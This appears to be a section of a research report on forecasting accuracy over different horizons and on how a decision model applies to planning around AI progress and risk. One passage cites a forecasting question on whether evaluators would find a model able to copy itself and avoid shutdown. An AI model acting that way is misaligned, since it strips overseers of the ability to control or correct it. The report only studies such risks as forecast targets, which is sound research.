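Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had happened.

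| Scenario | Brier, specialists | Brier, others | Log, specialists | Log, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war (what happened) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| War between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| War between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

The specialists lose their lead in both imagined histories because whoever gives an event the lower probability does worse if it happens. This shows how little a good record can reveal about rare disasters. If the true risk over those 25 years was 18 percent, the specialists' estimate was too low, but they still had an 82 percent chance of scoring better than the other group. Their record doesn't help with the longer forecasts either, because both groups gave nearly the same answers for 50 years (29 and 30 percent) and for 100 years (40 and 42 percent).

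The scores for nuclear proliferation were more robust. The specialists' lead grew slightly when Tetlock and colleagues counted Iran as having become a nuclear power, and specialists still led in a scenario where Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also became nuclear powers.

### Radical Skeptics and Moderate Meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues use these results to present a debate between two idealised camps. Radical Skeptics believe that disturbances too small to detect change the course of history. They conclude that long-range forecasting is futile and that apparent successes are luck. Moderate Meliorists agree that predictability tends to decline but expect it to last much longer on some topics than on others.

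Skeptics and meliorists can each explain away the results they dislike. Skeptics can say that Tetlock chose easy questions about slow-moving matters in a calm period. Tetlock did deliberately choose slow-moving matters, to give forecasters a fair chance. But the nuclear specialists kept their lead when the comparison included only the hard cases, defined either as the three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers or as a longer list including Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. Meliorists can blame the border specialists' failure on the rushed conditions, but the nuclear specialists worked under the same ones. A more plausible explanation is that political scientists know less about what moves borders than engineers know about what a bomb requires.

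To break the stalemate, Tetlock and colleagues want each camp to state numerical predictions before the next study. They suggest that Skeptics might expect specialists to have no advantage beyond five years, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, and Meliorists an advantage of 0.2, give or take 0.15. If these predictions are treated as bell curves, the nuclear specialists' measured advantage of 0.40 would favour the Meliorists by about 800 to 1, and the border specialists' slight disadvantage of 0.08 would favour the Skeptics by about 6 to 1. Neither ratio is strong evidence, because the predictions were made after the results and small samples produce sizeable differences by chance.

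These bets concern whether expertise helps. The generalists' results are more relevant to whether anyone can forecast 25 years ahead, and their AUC of 0.89 on nuclear status is much better than guessing. The strictest skepticism is hard to maintain for questions like these, though it could still be right about subjects that change faster.

Tetlock and colleagues also extend their curves to 50 and 100 years. On these projections, nuclear specialists would still beat someone who always says 50 percent after a century, while forecasters on borders would lose their advantage soon after 50 years. This is a weak basis for optimism because each curve rests on three horizons and always saying 50 percent is a poor strategy for rare events.

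### The Good Judgment Project and other forecasting records

There are more data on shorter horizons. The Good Judgment Project was Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored in the early 2010s. Most of its forecasts had horizons of one to six months, but some had longer ones. Open Philanthropy reproduced a graph from an unpublished report by the project. The graph plots AUC against the time left before a question closed.

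About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were close to chance, while superforecasters were clearly better than chance and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Both groups were almost always right just before closing. Muehlhauser thought the superforecasters' curve was at least compatible with a slow decline beyond a year, although the project had no data to confirm this.

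This graph seems to conflict with the 25-year study. Ordinary forecasters showed almost no discrimination one year ahead, yet Tetlock's generalists showed plenty 25 years ahead. The generalists were professionals, which may explain some of the gap, but differences between the questions probably explain more. Predicting whether Sweden will build a nuclear weapon by 2022 is easier than predicting how a current diplomatic dispute will end. Differences in difficulty can therefore outweigh a 25-fold difference in horizon, and a curve that compares different questions at different horizons may mostly reflect who chose the questions.

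Open Philanthropy's staff predict the results of their grants, for example that a charity will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the 743 predictions that staff had scored by March 2022 and found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50 percent.

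Prieto suspected that staff avoid long-range predictions about anything that looks hopelessly uncertain, so he did not conclude that distant events are as easy to predict as near ones. There was also little long-range evidence, because only 13 percent of the predictions were for four or more years ahead. Staff usually scored their own predictions, and had not yet scored another 487 that were overdue.

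Two public websites, PredictionBook and Metaculus, offer larger samples. PredictionBook users mostly choose their own questions, while Metaculus users write most of the questions for the whole community to answer. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* (niplav, 2022) analyses about 45,000 data points from each site. The Metaculus points are successive values of the community's combined forecast, so they contain much less independent information than 45,000 separate forecasts would.

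niplav compared accuracy and horizon in three ways, with different results.

| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | Slightly worse at longer horizons | Slightly *better* at longer horizons |
| Short-lived questions against long-lived ones | No clear difference | Slightly *better* on long-lived questions |
| Early and late forecasts on the same question | Early ones worse | Early ones worse |

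The first two relationships are tiny. Across all Metaculus forecasts, an extra year adds only about 0.005 to a Brier score of around 0.17. In the third comparison, which holds the question constant, accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens on both sites. Sempere made a similar correction in a comment on niplav's analysis, subtracting each question's average score from the scores of its forecasts. He also found that earlier forecasts were worse on both sites, though only very slightly.

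Prieto suggests that how accuracy changes with the horizon depends on who chooses the questions. Accuracy falls with the horizon in the Good Judgment Project, where outsiders chose the questions, and less clearly on Metaculus. It rises on PredictionBook, where forecasters can pick long-range questions that look easy. Prieto proposed checking this explanation with data from Hypermind, whose clients commission the questions. If he is right, accuracy there should fall with the horizon, as it does in the Good Judgment Project.

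niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance. Across all forecasts, the answers ranged from about a day to 18 years, depending on the site and the type of curve. One method, applied to each question separately, gave an average of more than 10²⁰ years. These data clearly cannot locate such a limit.

### Questions that get easier as time runs out

Comparing forecasts on the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions. But many questions are about whether something will happen *by* a certain date, and part of the answer to those becomes known while the question is open.

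Suppose forecasters are asked whether a large earthquake will strike a region this year. The chance is the same every day and adds up to 50 percent over the year, and nobody can predict earthquakes any better than that. On 1 January, the best forecast is 50 percent, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. By the middle of the year, the best forecast is 29 percent if there has been no earthquake and 100 percent if there has been one. The expected score, averaged over both cases, is 0.15. With a month to go, the expected score is 0.03.

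The scores improve greatly only because forecasters have seen more of the year go by. In December they know no more about the next day's earthquakes than they did in January, so someone deciding each morning whether to keep a rescue team on standby would gain nothing from the improvement. A question about a single day, such as whether there will be an earthquake on 31 December, would reveal the lack of skill, because the expected score would stay the same until that day.

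Some of the Good Judgment Project's questions were of this type, so this effect must explain part of the rise in accuracy just before the project's questions closed. The 25-year study has the opposite problem. Its forecasters made their forecasts for windows of different lengths at one time, and an early event such as Pakistan's test also counted in the longer windows.

### From falling curves to an accuracy profile

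All these curves show how much forecasters know in total at each horizon, while Millner and Heyen's accuracy profile covers only the new information that each forecast adds. In their model every forecast adds precision, so error falls as the event approaches, whatever the shape of the profile.

For example, if a prior with a precision of 0.1 is followed by ten forecasts that each have a precision of 0.1, the variance falls from 10 to 5 after the first forecast and to 0.91 after the tenth. If the earliest forecast instead has a precision of 0.55 and the other nine have 0.05 each, the variance still falls with every forecast and ends at 0.91. Error can therefore fall with each new forecast even if precision is the same at every horizon, or highest at the longest one.

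A flat stretch in a curve is more informative. Superforecasters were about as accurate 375 days ahead as 125 days ahead, which suggests that little useful information arrived between those points and most arrived in the last four months. If so, the profile would be concentrated at short horizons. But AUC cannot be converted into precision, and closing windows account for an unknown part of the late improvement. A cleaner estimate would need many forecasts, made at many horizons, of quantities on fixed dates, such as the price of oil on 31 December.

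Measuring exactly how accuracy falls with the horizon would not test Millner and Heyen's theorem, which is about what accuracy is worth. Even if ten-year forecasts were as accurate as one-year forecasts, a planner who can adjust cheaply every year might still gain more from extra accuracy at one year. Someone who cannot revise a decision, like the farmer choosing a crop, could benefit greatly from better ten-year forecasts even if the existing ones were useless. Which case applies depends on what the decision-maker can change later, and at what cost.

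## Where the model's assumptions fit decisions about AI

Millner and Heyen built their model with firms and climate adaptation in mind, and this report applies it to AI. Whether short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones for a decision about AI depends on how well the decision matches five of the model's assumptions.

### Useful short-range forecasts with independent errors

Anyone whose plans depended on AI progress between 2022 and 2025 had poor forecasts to work with. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were superforecasters and domain experts. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of the AI results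 surprised both groups, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
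| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. It is much more likely that each group underestimated how fast AI in general would improve, and that this one mistake affected all four answers.

A shared error does not average out as new forecasts arrive. Suppose each forecast has an error variance of 1. If the errors are independent, as in the model, the average of ten forecasts has a variance of 0.1. But if half the variance comes from an error all ten share, averaging reduces only the other half, and the variance is 0.55. Even a hundred forecasts would leave it above 0.5. Someone who wrongly assumed the ten forecasts were independent would think their average was over five times as precise as it was.

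The tournament results fit this pattern. Using the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which means many individual errors canceled out. However, the median did not beat a simple extrapolation of the recent trend, and individual forecasters did not even beat a forecast of no change. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, a decision-maker who already has a trend line may learn little from forecasts like these. The model's case for short horizons is weaker when forecasts add little to the prior.

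Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Users therefore could not have fixed the forecasts by assuming that all technology advances faster than forecasters expect.

Some forecasters learn more slowly than others from a shared mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

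More recent forecasts have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. FRI runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and reports some early results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) grades his own forecasts for the panel along with other people's.

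| Quantity and date | Median forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
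| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, end of 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey in late 2025 | FRI |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 | FRI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

The 2025 survey comes closest to meeting the model's assumptions. Its FrontierMath forecast was less than a point off, in a year when the best score rose by at least 16 points. Its forecasts for the other tests were too high on some and too low on others. A firm choosing AI tools for the following year could have used those forecasts.

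In the last three rows, forecasters seem to have consistently underestimated the pace of progress, which is also Todd's conclusion. Scoring forecasts before their deadline exaggerates this pattern, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can turn out too low by July, but no one can be sure it was too high until the year is over. The programming result is also based on only 15 problems, of which the best model solved five.

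Mathematics is a clearer case of a shared error. In a December 2024 survey, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, as Todd notes, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. FRI's panel did better, with its median expert giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

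Frequent short-range forecasts are also becoming easier to get. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI forecasters are likely about as accurate as superforecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. But copies of the same AI model probably make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand of their forecasts may contain little more information than a few.

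### Unrelated periods

In the model, news about 2030 gives no information about 2100. Some decisions about AI nearly fit this assumption. An office that depends on an AI service needs extra staff whenever the service fails, and if failures are random, one in March gives almost no information about whether the service will fail in June. But the assumption doesn't fit decisions that depend on how capable or dangerous AI will become. Developers build each generation of models on what they learned from the last, so news about one period gives information about later ones.

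People disagree about how much can be learned about 2100 from what happens by 2030. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The discussions changed these estimates little. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

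One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would discover that a model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

This makes the model's assumption look almost right, but convergence is a poor measure of how much people learn. An answer that made both sides more worried could be very informative without bringing them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that at least half of each group had a question at least 5 to 10 percent as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. They illustrate this with a concerned participant whose estimate would change from 25 percent to about 6 percent after one answer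 and 30 percent after the other. These are only people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and most of the questions will not resolve until 2030.

If periods are connected, short-range information may be worth more than in the model, because each outcome also provides information about later years. Good short-range forecasters might then be the best people to ask about the distant future too. So far, there is no evidence of this for existential risk. In FRI's tournament, the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risks were all close to zero, though the 38 questions, only some of them about AI, may have been too few to reveal a modest link. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually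 extreme short-range ones, so short-range scores gave little help in deciding whether to believe their long-range forecasts.

### An outside environment

Small firms and schools that decide how pupils may use AI have no influence on how fast AI improves, so they can treat its progress as outside their control, as a town treats the climate. Leading developers and large states, however, help determine what they are trying to forecast. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

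Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

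Two to three days is 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. Both judgements could be right, since six weeks may matter a lot to Anthropic's position in the race but little to when the first dangerous system appears anywhere. If the estimate is roughly correct, a leading developer acting alone can treat the date of the first dangerous system as almost fixed, but not the safety of its own models, and improving their safety was a main purpose of the delay. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. The model's assumption fits the states that could negotiate one even less well, because together they could change the date by years.

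Actors with this much influence need forecasts of what would happen under each option, such as the level of risk with and without an agreement. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge for AI forecasters, so easily made short-range forecasts may not yet help much with these decisions.

### Adjustment in every period

A school can rewrite its AI rules every term, but a company that builds a data center has to commit to a site and a grid connection years before it can use them, and can't cheaply convert a half-finished building to another use. The median expert on FRI's panel expected the total capacity of the world's largest data centers to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Builders have to make many of the decisions needed for that growth well before then.

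Millner and Heyen's conclusion that horizons of one to four steps matter most therefore means something very different in each case.

| Length of a step | One to four steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3 months to 1 year | 2.5 years |
| One year | 1 to 4 years | 10 years |
| Two years | 2 to 8 years | 20 years |

An eight-year forecast is still fairly short-range for someone who can change course only every two years. Even if new forecasts come out every week, they accumulate until that person can next act on them.

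Reviewing a decision every quarter instead of every two years shortens the useful range of forecasts by less than a factor of eight. A bad choice does less harm in three months than in two years, so the same adjustment cost is larger by comparison, and α rises from, say, 3 to 24. If payoffs are discounted by 5 percent per year, the weight that the best decision gives to future conditions halves with about every 2.2 years further ahead for two-year steps, and about every 0.8 years for quarterly steps.

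Yearly reviews may be too slow for some decisions about AI. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test whose tasks humans can solve, and the best AI models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If a school revises its rules every summer, a change that large could happen between two revisions.

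### Symmetric and recoverable losses

If a school's AI rules are too strict for a term, pupils miss some useful practice, and if they are too loose, some pupils hand in work they didn't do. These losses may be about equally bad, and the school can change the rules the next term. By contrast, a developer that spends too much on securing a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) wastes money, but one that spends too little may have them stolen and cannot undo the theft.

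When one outcome is catastrophic, the decision depends on the probability of that outcome. A quadratic loss does not describe such cases well, because under it a small chance of disaster matters only to the extent that it changes the average. In the model, the decision-maker can also always adjust again. After human extinction no further adjustment is possible, so better forecasts cannot make up for a missed warning.

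Irreversibility does not always favour long-range forecasts. A developer that can postpone the public release of a model's weights can wait for further test results, so it will have short-range information before it takes the irreversible step. Long-range forecasts are needed when harm will come unless someone starts preparing early.

Suppose a safeguard costs 2, takes five years to build and prevents a disaster that would cost 100. If the disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is 1, so the safeguard is not worth building without a warning. Even a perfect forecast one year ahead is worthless, because it comes too late. A less accurate warning five years ahead could be valuable. If it detects 80 percent of disasters and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of other cases, an alarm raises the chance of disaster to about 7.5 percent. That makes the safeguard worth building,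 and the warning system reduces the expected loss from 1 to about 0.41, including the cost of the safeguard.

But a distant warning helps only if it is accurate enough to act on. If false alarms occurred in 50 percent of the cases without a disaster, an alarm would raise the estimated chance of disaster to only 1.6 percent. This is below the 2 percent needed to justify the safeguard, so the warning would be worthless however early it came.

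The value of a warning also depends on what people already believe. With the more accurate warning system, someone who shared the concerned group's final estimate of 20 percent would build the safeguard with or without an alarm, since the chance of disaster would still be about 5 percent if no alarm came. Someone who shared the skeptics' estimate of 0.12 percent would not build it even after an alarm, which would raise their estimate to only about 1 percent. The warning would have no value to either person because it wouldn't change what they did. But actual skeptics may have a lower threshold for action than this example assumes. One of them told Rosenberg and colleagues that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.
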